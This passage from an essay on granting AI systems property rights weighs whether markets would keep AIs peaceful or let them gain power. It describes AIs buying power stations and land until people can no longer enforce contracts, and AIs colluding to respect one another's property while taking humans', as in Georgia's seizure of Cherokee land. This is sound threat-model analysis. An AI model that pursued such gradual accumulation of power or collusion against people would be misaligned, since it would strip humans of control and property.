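Property rights would also let an AI buy the things that make it stronger. Each sale might be fair and not worth stopping on its own, but after enough of them people could no longer enforce any contract. In that case, Fearon's slices would be ordinary purchases. Governments could reduce this risk by letting AIs rent power stations but not own them, or by limiting how much land and electricity any AI could control. An AI would have reason to respect those limits as long as people or other AIs could enforce them.

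Secure property might be valuable to AIs even if they don't need human work. An AI that can earn money and buy what it needs may gain more from a peaceful economy than from a war that could destroy its data centres. If it helps to establish that the strong can take whatever they want, a newer and stronger AI may later do the same to it. Laws that protect people's land could also protect the AI's power stations.

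This is a better argument for peace when an AI wants only physical inputs, because it does not require people to be useful. It requires several AIs, none of them strong enough to ignore the rest, and they would also need a reason to include people in the system of property rights. AIs could agree to respect one another's property while taking everyone else's, much as Georgia recorded its citizens' titles to land it had taken from the Cherokee. Excluding people would be harder if they and the AIs owned shares in the same companies and relied on the same courts, because an AI that cancelled human claims might put its own at risk.
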